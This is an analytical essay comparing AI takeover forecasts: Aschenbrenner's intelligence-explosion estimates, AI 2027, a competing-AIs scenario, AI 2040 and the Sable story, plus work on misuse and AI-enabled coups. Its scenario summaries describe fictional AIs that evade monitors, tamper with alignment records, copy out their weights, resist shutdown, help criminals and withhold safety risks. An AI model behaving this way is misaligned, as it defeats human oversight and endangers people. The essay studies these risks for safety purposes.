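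A *New Yorker* article from November 2026, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credits Aschenbrenner with predicting the scale of spending on AI, Chinese spying on AI companies, and models that outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. He has also kept close to his original dates. In a letter to his fund's investors that month, he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he projects in the letter that Anthropic's model Claude will automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with a superhuman AI researcher by the end of the year. He noted that he had assumed the curve behind the Claude figures rather than fitting it to data. Anthropic is his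 fund's largest private holding, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, cautions that Aschenbrenner is not a neutral observer.

### A decade of progress in a year

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers could run on the chips he expected in 2027. He assumes tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing $1 an hour, and that a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens. At those rates, 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so this would match about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. If the company kept half the chips for experiments, it would still have the equivalent of 100 million researchers.

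It could also run fewer copies at higher speed, perhaps a million at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers don't matter much, since he only wants to show that such a workforce is plausible. The calculation assumes that a token from the machine is as useful as a token of a good researcher's thought.

A leading company had a few hundred researchers when he wrote, so 100 million automated researchers would be several hundred thousand times as many, but he assumes they would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster. AI 2027 gives its superhuman AI researcher a speedup of 25 times. At half an OOM a year, human researchers would take a decade to make 5 OOMs of progress, and the automated ones would take a year. The result would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from the level of an expert. Redwood Research gives a similar median estimate,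 about 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation if the company goes as fast as it can.

### What could slow it down

Aschenbrenner thinks the most important bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Automated researchers would have no more of it than human researchers would, and might spend much of their time waiting for results. But he argues that they would only need to use it ten times as effectively. Researchers can test most ideas on small models, and by his estimate a company could soon do 100,000 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a year. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that they could cut the computing power used on most projects by a factor of three to ten if they avoided silly bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. Automated researchers could also learn from every experiment the company had ever run. An intern told him that a senior researcher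 could already predict the results of experiments the intern suggested, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to become better at this than any human.

Aschenbrenner found his friend James Bradbury's counterargument the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, which suggests that extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Aschenbrenner answers that few of these academics are both good enough and working on language models, and that they don't know the methods companies keep secret. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be racing ahead. These replies make a tenfold gain believable, but they rest mostly on conversations and rumour, and nobody had measured the gain. Others also doubted the premises, including Kannegieter (2024), who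 wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* that they needed more scrutiny.

Partial automation would help much less than full automation. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the other 30% at their old pace, research would speed up by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do at least 90% of the work. By the same calculation, the investor letter's step from 50% to 95% automation would raise the maximum speedup from 2 times to 20 times.

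Aschenbrenner accepts this point and expects the last part of the job to be hard to automate. In his slower forecast, early automated engineers speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems that can do more than 90% of the research speed it up by at least 3 times, and the tenfold gain comes in 2028 or 2029. His essay on government involvement, *IV. The Project*, has similar dates, with the explosion under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

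Another problem is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If the next 100-fold gain also took only ten times the effort, and the improved AI could supply 100 times the effort, progress would sustain itself. But companies' computing power also grew then, and if this produced some of the gains, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution. He also argues that the one-off jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million could bring several orders of magnitude of efficiency even if progress then slowed. There must be a physical limit somewhere, because 25 more orders of magnitude would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations, but he doubts that it lies within the next 5.

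The length of training runs matters for safety as well as speed. A big run takes months, so a company might do only one or two during the intelligence explosion and put several orders of magnitude of improvements into each. Aschenbrenner finds this "kind of scary", because a new model might then be far more capable than the last, leaving the company no intermediate models to practise on.

### Why alignment becomes acute in that year

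When Aschenbrenner wrote, companies aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. As he explains in *IIIc. Superalignment*, the model tries things, people rate the results, and training reinforces what they rate highly. This works only while people can judge the results. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, a rater won't know whether the code contains a security backdoor, so training can't reward safe code or penalize unsafe code. An early sign of the problem was that raters' pay had risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for experts on the hardest questions.

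Training may also reward misbehaviour, as it does in AI 2027. Aschenbrenner's example is a model that learns to run a business by trial and error, where lying and fraud can make money. Unlike AI 2027, he doesn't predict which goals the model would end up with. He thinks everything might be fine by default, but says nobody knows how to guarantee even that a superintelligence won't lie or break the law.

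He is optimistic that researchers could solve this if progress were gradual, because they could find and fix failures that were still minor. But an intelligence explosion might leave them less than a year between the last models for which human feedback works and the first for which it doesn't. Failures would also become more dangerous over those months, so the first serious one that anyone noticed could already be a catastrophe. A failure in 2024 might mean that a chatbot said a bad word, but a superintelligence might copy itself out of the data centre and hack the military.

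The models would also become more alien. By the end of the intelligence explosion, automated researchers would have made at least a decade's worth of advances, and earlier AI systems would have designed the architecture and training of the latest ones. Methods that worked on familiar models might not work on these.

People would probably also lose the ability to read the models' reasoning, as they do in AI 2027. Aschenbrenner thinks the first automated researchers may well think out loud in English, but he is almost certain that the models at the end of the explosion won't.

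Decision-makers would face all this under great pressure and with only ambiguous evidence. Aschenbrenner describes a company that catches a model misbehaving in a test and adjusts the training until the problem goes away. Its automated researchers then report that the alignment measurements look good, but people don't fully understand or trust them, and China has just stolen the weights. OpenBrain's committee faces much the same choice in AI 2027.

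Supervision becomes difficult before superintelligence because AI abilities are uneven. A system can't replace a researcher until it can do the parts of the job it is worst at, such as long-term planning or coordination. By then, it will be far better than people at skills that are easier to train. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the first automated researchers to already be superhuman coders, submitting million-line changes in languages they invented. He compares their human supervisors to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD, and the supervisors of a true superintelligence to a first grader.

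### Getting AI to do the alignment research

Aschenbrenner wants people to align the somewhat-superhuman systems at the start of the intelligence explosion, then have those systems work out how to align their successors. He doesn't expect people to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves.

For the first step he relies on several partial methods. Checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, a paper that takes months to write may take only hours to judge. An AI assistant could help a human reviewer by pointing out the one suspicious line in a million. A model's honesty on questions that people can check might also carry over to questions that they can't. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. The larger model's generalization made up for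 part of the gap between the two. This is encouraging, though a model that is only better informed than its supervisor is easier to deal with than one that tries to deceive it. He also hopes that tools can detect lying from a model's internal states, and that simple measures can keep its reasoning readable for longer.

If people could trust these systems, they would have millions of alignment researchers. Aschenbrenner says companies should be willing to devote a large fraction of their computing power to this work, and should have extremely high confidence in their methods before going up another order of magnitude. At five orders of magnitude a year, they would have to reach that confidence about every ten weeks.

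Aschenbrenner had serious doubts about the plan. People wouldn't be sure that the first systems were aligned, so they couldn't trust them to be honest about their alignment research. Alignment work might also fall behind capabilities work, because it lacks clear measures of success and because an international race would push companies to put capabilities first. He thought there was a "pretty reasonable shot" that the first step would mostly work, but the intelligence explosion that would follow worried him much more. In 2024 he thought that perhaps a few dozen serious researchers were working on the problem and that no company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

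Aschenbrenner also wants defences that would keep an alignment failure from becoming a disaster. He suggests cutting data centres off from outside networks and having trusted models monitor less trusted ones, perhaps using as much computing power for monitoring as for the work itself. Companies could also leave biology and chemistry out of the training data and delay the riskiest kinds of training for as long as possible. Some of these measures would also protect against misuse, since a model that knows no biology would be less useful to a terrorist and monitoring could catch rogue employees. Aschenbrenner admits that a true superintelligence could probably get round almost any security scheme, so these defences would mostly gain time.

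### The dangers he ranks higher

Near the beginning of his essay on superalignment, Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", though the essay can easily leave the opposite impression. In a footnote, he says he is most worried about things going "totally crazy" around superintelligence, which includes new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers that nobody has foreseen. He adds that history gives reason not to underrate authoritarianism, and that superintelligence might let authoritarians dominate for billions of years.

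He gives his reasons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on rivalry with China. Technology has made destruction steadily cheaper, and he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Superintelligence might produce a pathogen that spreads silently before it kills and that even terrorists could afford, or mosquito-sized drones that carry poison. Taking a historical view, he says the greatest existential risk from AGI is that it will let people develop new means of mass death. North Korea already has a bioweapons programme, and he suspects it is limited mainly by the ability of a small circle of scientists, a limit that millions of superintelligent researchers would remove.

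He also fears that people could use AI to create a permanent dictatorship. Past dictators could lose power in a coup or a rebellion, but a robotic army and police force would obey one leader completely, and near-perfect lie detectors could identify anyone disloyal. Better alignment would not prevent this, because a dictator would want an AI that reliably followed orders.

Like the danger from misalignment, these dangers from people grow once AI research is automated. In a footnote to its essay on the intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* says that AI research may be easier to automate than biology. The explosion might therefore happen before AI can help create extreme bioweapons, without a smaller biological scare beforehand as a warning. Elsewhere, Aschenbrenner does expect models that help novices make bioweapons to be among the first frightening demonstrations.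 But the weapons that worry him most would come from superintelligent researchers, after AI research is automated.

Misuse risk would thus rise steeply at about the same time as misalignment risk. In the first section's invented figures, misalignment overtook misuse because misuse risk stayed flat or grew more slowly, but Aschenbrenner gives no reason to expect either. In his account, misalignment is most dangerous in the year or so after AI automates research, but it does not clearly overtake misuse by states. He gives no probabilities for either risk, and "biggest" could mean most likely or most harmful.

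The ranking also depends on what counts as misuse. A government that builds a superintelligence for conquest is misusing AI only under the wider definition. If two countries go to war because each fears that the other is about to pull ahead, perhaps nobody has misused AI or lost control of it. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner mentions both the risk that people destroy one another with the new technology and the risk that they can't control it, without ranking them.

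### How theft uses up the time for safety

The scenario that most worries Aschenbrenner involves both misuse and misalignment. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his essay on security, China or another adversary steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Even if the thief had been far behind, it could use the stolen model for AI research and start its own intelligence explosion, which would erase America's lead.

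As in AI 2027, the theft does much of its harm by leaving less time for alignment. Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to be able to take, say, an extra six months for alignment research in the middle of the explosion. A country with a two-year lead could do so and still be a year and a half ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind if its rival kept going. At 5 OOMs a year, the rival would gain 2.5 OOMs during the pause, which is roughly a 300-fold improvement. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a war, so he expects neither side would dare to stop. The thief might also skip the precautions a responsible project would take, and either of the two hurried attempts to build a superintelligence could go wrong.

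This is a large part of why he favours a government project with military-grade security. He has little hope for a safety treaty while the race is close, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would rather have the United States and its allies build a clear lead, then offer China a deal once it knows it can't win. An obvious weakness of the plan is that trying to win the race may speed it up. The plan also helps alignment only if the leading side is willing to use some of its lead to work on safety.

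In 2024 Aschenbrenner doubted that there would be much of a lead to use for alignment. By Google DeepMind's own account, its security was at level 0 on a scale where a company would need level 3 to keep out a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after a private company ran a crash programme to protect them, if China made the theft its top priority. Better protection would need new hardware and very different data centres, which take years to develop. Security work therefore has to begin years before anyone builds an automated researcher, because it determines how much time people will have to align that researcher.

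## Other takeover scenarios and the milestones they rest on

Three later scenarios help show which milestone a takeover depends on, because each changes an assumption in *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), automated research produces a misaligned AI that resists shutdown, and rival companies trail the leader by only a month. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to keep automated research from running out of control, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe Sable, a single AI system that escapes before anyone has automated AI research and takes over without it.

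| Scenario | Misuse in the story | What makes misalignment decisive | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing AIs | China steals model weights, and terrorists and criminals later get the AI's help | The first superhuman AI researcher | Shutting the AI down before the second theft |
| AI 2040 | Mainly the threat of bioterrorism | A fast intelligence explosion | The US–China deal, if it holds |
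| Sable | Criminals use tools that Sable supplies | The escape of one capable system | A company that stops at the first warning signs |

### Rivals one month behind

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a comfortable lead over other American companies. The competing-AIs scenario instead puts it in a close race with two firms, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive, so the rivalry can't be the only reason for the different ending.

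China steals the weights of Agent-2, a familiar kind of early misuse. The rivalry matters more for its effect on what the companies sell. They need revenue and investors, so they release powerful models sooner than OpenBrain does in AI 2027. NeuroMorph's model updates a hospital network's drug-dispensing software and removes a rarely used safety check to make it faster. Four patients die, and the company's logs show that the model knew about the risk of overdoses and didn't tell the engineers.

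The model had learned in training that speed scored well. Nobody had misused it, and it wasn't plotting against anyone. The deaths lead to protests, more federal oversight and $1.5 billion for safety research, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. The author concludes that early releases probably make a loss of control less likely, because people find out what AI can do while there is still time to respond. One reader commented that the public would forget four deaths within days.

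Misalignment becomes decisive in September 2027, when OpenBrain builds the adversarially misaligned Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher. The author kept this milestone and the rest of the timeline from AI 2027 to study the effects of other changes, so the scenario doesn't test whether an earlier or later milestone would have been more plausible.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims and prepares to leave. It treats copying its own weights out of the company as a last resort, for much the same reasons Lifland gave AXRP. But Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security, and it lets the next Chinese theft succeed. China's leading model is also misaligned, and the two AIs join forces. A state's misuse therefore gives a misaligned AI a way out, in addition to cutting America's lead as it did in AI 2027.

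The American government then has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its records and the results are ambiguous, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the shutdown works. Kokotajlo admits in a comment on the new scenario that the successful shutdown was a flaw in the old one, and that Agent-4 would realistically have found some way to resist.

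Agent-4 responds by publishing its weights and offering its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. It also helps hackers, terrorists and organized criminals, partly because a crime wave makes governments more willing to let it run their policing. If someone traces a crime back to it, Agent-4 claims that a user jailbroke it.

This makes the two dangers very hard to measure separately. A terrorist who asks Agent-4 for help intends harm, which is misuse by the DeepMind definition, but Agent-4 has sought out the terrorist for its own purposes. Officials who classified attacks by who carried them out would blame misuse for much of the damage and might conclude that misalignment was still the smaller problem.

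Once Agent-4 has escaped, automated research works against it, because the United States has far more computing power and puts over 300,000 automated researchers to work on Elara-3, which will soon be the stronger system. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and that waiting would reduce it. They try to provoke a war and fail, then negotiate. Under the deal, China's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies, and people keep the Earth. The author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

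OpenBrain had one clear chance to prevent all this, between its alignment researchers' warning at the end of September and the theft in early October. After that, the outcome depended on a rival having an aligned model, and the author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Elaris had trained an earlier model to be honest about its own behaviour, which let the company notice when later versions drifted. The treaty also depended on preparation, because inspectors needed equipment that people had already invested in to check data centres. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

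### AI 2040: capable researchers without an explosion

AI 2040 recommends a course of action called Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both AI 2040 and AI 2027, explains that the world starts out much as in AI 2027, but American leaders make only good decisions from then on, while other countries pursue their own interests as usual. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but do think they can slow it down until the world is ready.

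Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan's most important rule is a ban on rapid intelligence explosions. The United States and China instead set a common ceiling on AI ability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as good as the top human expert in every profession, though cheaper and much faster. Around 2040, if the two countries are very sure these systems are aligned, they give the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that and has to meet a stricter standard of proof.

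The long stop comes at expert level because people could probably still control such systems. Human experts could judge whether an expert-level AI's work was right. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did, and the data centres' connections would be so slow that a model would need decades to smuggle out its weights. Companies would also have no competitive reason to switch to models whose reasoning people can't read. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

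Plan A uses AIs as good as the top human experts to do AI research, with billions of copies working on alignment through the 2030s. The plan therefore permits automated researchers but forbids the runaway growth that usually follows them in these scenarios. In AI 2027 the two arrive within months of each other, so it is hard to tell which of them is the danger. AI 2040 suggests that the danger comes from combining an AI that can design its successors with a race that leaves nobody time to check them. On this view, the crossover depends partly on how fast companies and governments decide to go.

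AI 2040 also sketches what happens if the president chooses differently. In Plan D, companies race on as they do now. In Plan C, the US uses up its lead over China to work on safety for a few months, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to make the lead last longer. Plan S stops the development of new AI altogether. Kokotajlo thinks a few months probably wouldn't be enough. A smart misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so researchers couldn't simply test for the problem and fix it. They might also have to stop and restart development several times on the way to superintelligence.

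Safety may also make AI less efficient. Kokotajlo suggests, as an illustration, that reasoning people can't read might be five times as efficient as reasoning in text. If algorithms improved at Aschenbrenner's usual pace of half an order of magnitude a year, a company that kept to text would need about 17 months to make up the difference, or about seven weeks if research went ten times faster. Seven weeks is still longer than the leader's one-month lead in the competing-AIs scenario, and Elaris does fall behind for this reason.

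### Misuse during the longer wait

Kokotajlo ranked five big problems with building superintelligence by how much they worry him. Loss of control to the AIs comes first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war and the loss of jobs. Misuse by "weak actors", meaning terrorists, criminals and small rogue states, comes last. He expects defenders to have more money and better AI than attackers in most fields, with bioweapons as the main exception. He ranks misalignment well ahead of misuse, but he puts harm done by powerful states and company leaders under other headings. Much of what he ranks second and third would also count as misuse under the wider definition.

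To counter terrorism under Plan A, governments would invest heavily in protection against the attacks that AI makes easier. AI systems would refuse dangerous requests, and companies would keep the weights to themselves so that nobody could train the refusals away. Alexander adds that AI-driven industry would operate only in special zones under international inspection, because the technology that cures cancer might also make a pathogen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his answer on misuse was less satisfying than his answers on the other problems, which he attributed to misuse being low on the list of problems.

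Other parts of the plan make misuse harder to contain. Companies would have to publish how they train their most powerful systems, which should help safety researchers and expose hidden loyalties. Others could also learn from this how to build them, so the plan relies on controlling the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Using a capable model to make a weapon might take far less computing power than an intelligence explosion would. Alexander also warns that chips and algorithms will keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and inspections could no longer keep up.

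So the plan allows for a longer pause if alignment remains unsolved, but waiting indefinitely carries its own risks. Alexander argues that as the delay goes on, alignment research reduces the danger from AI itself, while the accumulated danger from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats grows. Eventually further delay does more harm than good, though he thinks that would take decades. With an invented risk of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe from misuse during a ten-year delay would be nearly 10%, which is most of the roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe that Kokotajlo cites for Plan A as a whole.

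The deal might also break down. By then the world would have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and a new race would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. Under the plan, each side therefore builds new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve alignment in time.

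### Sable: one system that escapes notice

In the Sable story, a company called Galvanic has just trained Sable, a reasoning model with a humanlike long-term memory. Sable reasons in numbers instead of words and improves when it runs on more machines. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's monitors no longer recognize signs of resistance, and it realizes that it could achieve more without its constraints. It solves some of the problems in a way that influences what the next round of training will reinforce. Galvanic is pleased with the results and sells the model to other companies.

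Sable's copies steal its weights and set up a hidden group on about 2,000 chips. Sable then tries to make itself more intelligent, but finds that it has an alignment problem of its own. More training might change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. It therefore stays at roughly the same level for years while it gathers money, helpers and influence. Later it causes a pandemic that makes people depend on its medical help and on robots to replace dead workers. Three years after its first night, it understands its own workings, improves itself repeatedly and becomes superintelligent within the story's last chapter.

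Humans lose control first and the intelligence explosion comes years later, the reverse of the order in AI 2027. A single system is enough to cause the loss of control if it is capable enough and escapes notice. Sable does some AI research in the meantime, refining its own methods of thought and secretly replacing Galvanic's next model with one of its own design. But no company hands its research over to AI, and Sable doesn't gain its control over the world through faster research.

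In the story, misuse is mostly a tool or a disguise for Sable. Sable supplies criminal organizations with sophisticated software, much as Agent-4 does. When the pandemic begins, the police arrest a researcher who says his AI encouraged him to make a beneficial virus, although in the logs his model warns him against it. To investigators, he looks like a reckless human who ignored a well-behaved AI. As in the competing-AIs scenario, people who judged by visible events would probably worry about the wrong danger.

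Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending of their story is a prediction. On the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that a story in which a more careful company loses control of a much smarter AI would have been harder to write (*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*). They deliberately kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. The long gap between takeover and superintelligence is therefore partly a storytelling choice, not a forecast that takeover will come before automated research. It does show that they consider automated research unnecessary for takeover.

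AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version of the story, says that the book gives Sable several abilities that the most powerful models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers. The video's makers changed some of these to bring Sable closer to existing systems. Sable's abilities also leap ahead in a single night, which leaves Galvanic almost no chance to notice anything. If the same abilities came over several models, the company would have more opportunities to catch a less skilful takeover attempt.

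Lifland's argument against escape applies here too. Sable's hidden group has one hundredth of the chips it had on its first night, and other companies are still training new models. Yudkowsky and Soares have Sable sabotage those rivals, but some military laboratories are out of its reach, and this threat is part of why it takes more drastic measures. Agent-4 faces the same threat from Elara-3 and settles for a quarter of outer space. How much a takeover relies on automated research therefore depends largely on what other AI companies are doing. An escaped system could perhaps take years if progress elsewhere were slow or easy to disrupt, but in an intelligence explosion it would be out of date within months unless it controlled part of the research.

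The book argues for stopping much earlier than Plan A does. It places the point of no return at Galvanic's decision to continue despite the warning signs, and calls the company's carelessness one of the weakest points in the story, though it predicts that real companies will be worse. A sufficiently cautious company would have shut Sable down and backed off instead of trying cleverer fixes until the warnings disappeared, and would have called for every AI company to stop, including itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty along these lines that would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe uses. Its reasons include misuse by malicious actors, misalignment and international instability. Plan A allows AI to reach expert level under guard,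 which would be hard to justify if a system like Sable could escape unnoticed before then.

### How independent the scenarios are

AI 2027, the competing-AIs scenario and AI 2040 all treat automated research as the turning point, but they are closer to one opinion than to three. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write the first and third, and were heavily involved in choosing the events of the second. Its author wrote it in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that the AI Futures Project recommends on its website. He was surprised that his ending, in which an AI enforces a treaty, came out so much like AI 2027's slowdown. He had borrowed the treaty-enforcing AI from AI 2027, and couldn't say whether the resemblance reflected something real or only a lack of imagination.

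Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author would put the turn at automated research 80% of the time if that were correct and 40% of the time if it weren't. One author's choice then doubles the odds that it is correct. Three independent choices would multiply the odds by eight, but three texts that follow a single judgement would still only double them.

The CFG and GO-Science scenarios add little to this count. CFG, a European think tank, divides its five scenarios partly by whether AI-automated research leads to rapid growth in AI capabilities, which it treats as an open question. It also sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, rapid progress comes with severe risks from misaligned systems and a race in which safety gets less attention. This fits the general pattern, but it doesn't establish which milestone connects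 rapid progress to those risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more independent of Alexander's group on the milestone than on misalignment. Alexander refers readers to their book for the argument that going too fast leads to misaligned AI, so the two groups share some of their reasoning. Their circles also overlap. The competing-AIs scenario thanks a Brian Abeyta for feedback, and someone of that name, probably the same person, co-wrote the MIRI treaty proposal. Both groups describe dangerous AIs whose reasoning people can't read, and both assume that training can instil unintended goals. If those assumptions are wrong, the scenarios could all fail.

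Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of what the AI Futures Project believes about misalignment, but their case for a takeover doesn't depend on automated research. Concluding that misalignment becomes the main danger when AI automates AI research therefore also requires assuming that an AI system without a part in the research would be too weak, too visible or too quickly outdated to take over. Aschenbrenner reached a similar turning point by arguing from how fast human supervision would fail, and his argument would apply even if no AI ever tried to escape.

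## The case that automated research makes human misuse as dangerous

The scenarios that treat automated research as the turning point are mostly about how it would strengthen AI systems. It would also strengthen the people who control those systems, and if the danger from people rose as fast as the danger from AI, misalignment might never become the greater danger. One concern is ordinary misuse, because automated research could give governments and others new weapons. The other is power concentration, which could count as misuse by insiders.

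### A century of technology in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research group Forethought, argues that some problems other than alignment will arrive too early for aligned AI to solve them. It therefore rejects the view that everything depends on alignment, according to which people either fail to align AI and lose power for good, or succeed and use the aligned AI to solve all their other problems.

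They start with research in general, not just research on AI. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that research effort by AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as humans, the total would grow at close to the AI rate.

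In their model, a century of progress in a decade takes roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. That scenario leaves out any feedback loop of AI improving AI, which they consider roughly as likely as not. New weapons could therefore come quickly even without an intelligence explosion like the one in AI 2027. However, the allowance for experiments is a guess, and much of the conclusion depends on it.

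Political decisions would not speed up to match. If the events of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

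*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the developments that would matter most in such a decade "grand challenges". AI takeover is one of them. Others are takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. Some of the weapons also appear in Aschenbrenner's essays, such as engineered pathogens and insect-sized drones. A large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth. Nuclear arsenals could also grow along with the industry that builds them. Even a defensive invention might start a war. A country with an effective missile shield could strike first without fear of retaliation, so a rival might attack before the shield was ready.

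MacAskill and his co-author expect all this to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe significantly for many years. That undercuts the assumption that misuse risk stays flat. But they also expect technology to help with defence, through measures such as germ-killing indoor lighting and better protective equipment. They give no probabilities for the separate challenges. Their list is good evidence that the danger from people would grow, but it doesn't show whether that danger would keep pace with the danger from misalignment, which they say is still much more neglected than it should be.

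### Why a power grab would need fewer people

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running, and staff who know about the plan to keep quiet. Any of them might refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Once AI systems do the work of staff and soldiers, a leader no longer needs the cooperation of many people, and a perfectly obedient AI makes matters worse because it will never refuse an unlawful order.

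According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people other than a head of government could also take control of an automated army. They could be foreign hackers, or insiders at the company that built the army who had planted hidden instructions in it.

AI 2027 describes two ways in which someone could gain control of the AI systems. A few executives and security staff could train the systems to be secretly loyal to them, then have those systems build the same loyalty into the next generation. Or someone could use a formal position. For example, if the Spec told the AI to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive could order it to make its successors secretly obedient, which would probably be legal.

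In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 uses the same opportunity for itself when it designs Agent-5. Letting an AI design its successor, which makes misalignment so dangerous in that scenario, therefore also helps a disloyal executive.

Automated research also weakens the people best placed to object. AI companies need their researchers, so they have to worry about losing them. MacAskill and his co-author suggest that computer scientists band together and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The two want scientists to do this soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

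Soldiers would be harder to replace than researchers. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, but a month later the robot army is still much smaller than human armies because factories have to build the robots. A military coup might therefore come well after AI automates research. A political takeover could come sooner, for example if an executive replaced subordinates with loyal AI systems, or if a politician got superhuman campaign advice and kept it from rivals.

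### Who gives the orders in the slowdown ending

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027's race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of Agent-4 and questions them separately about their earlier research. Unable to coordinate their answers, the copies contradict one another, and the researchers learn enough to shut Agent-4 down. They then build Safer-1, which reasons in English. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned. But the researchers can read its reasoning to see which training methods instil the right goals, and by January 2028 they have an aligned successor.

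OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to make five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The heads of those companies join the Oversight Committee, which then has five to ten executives and about as many officials, including the president. So the measure that gives OpenBrain time to build a safer AI also leaves 10 to 20 people in control of it.

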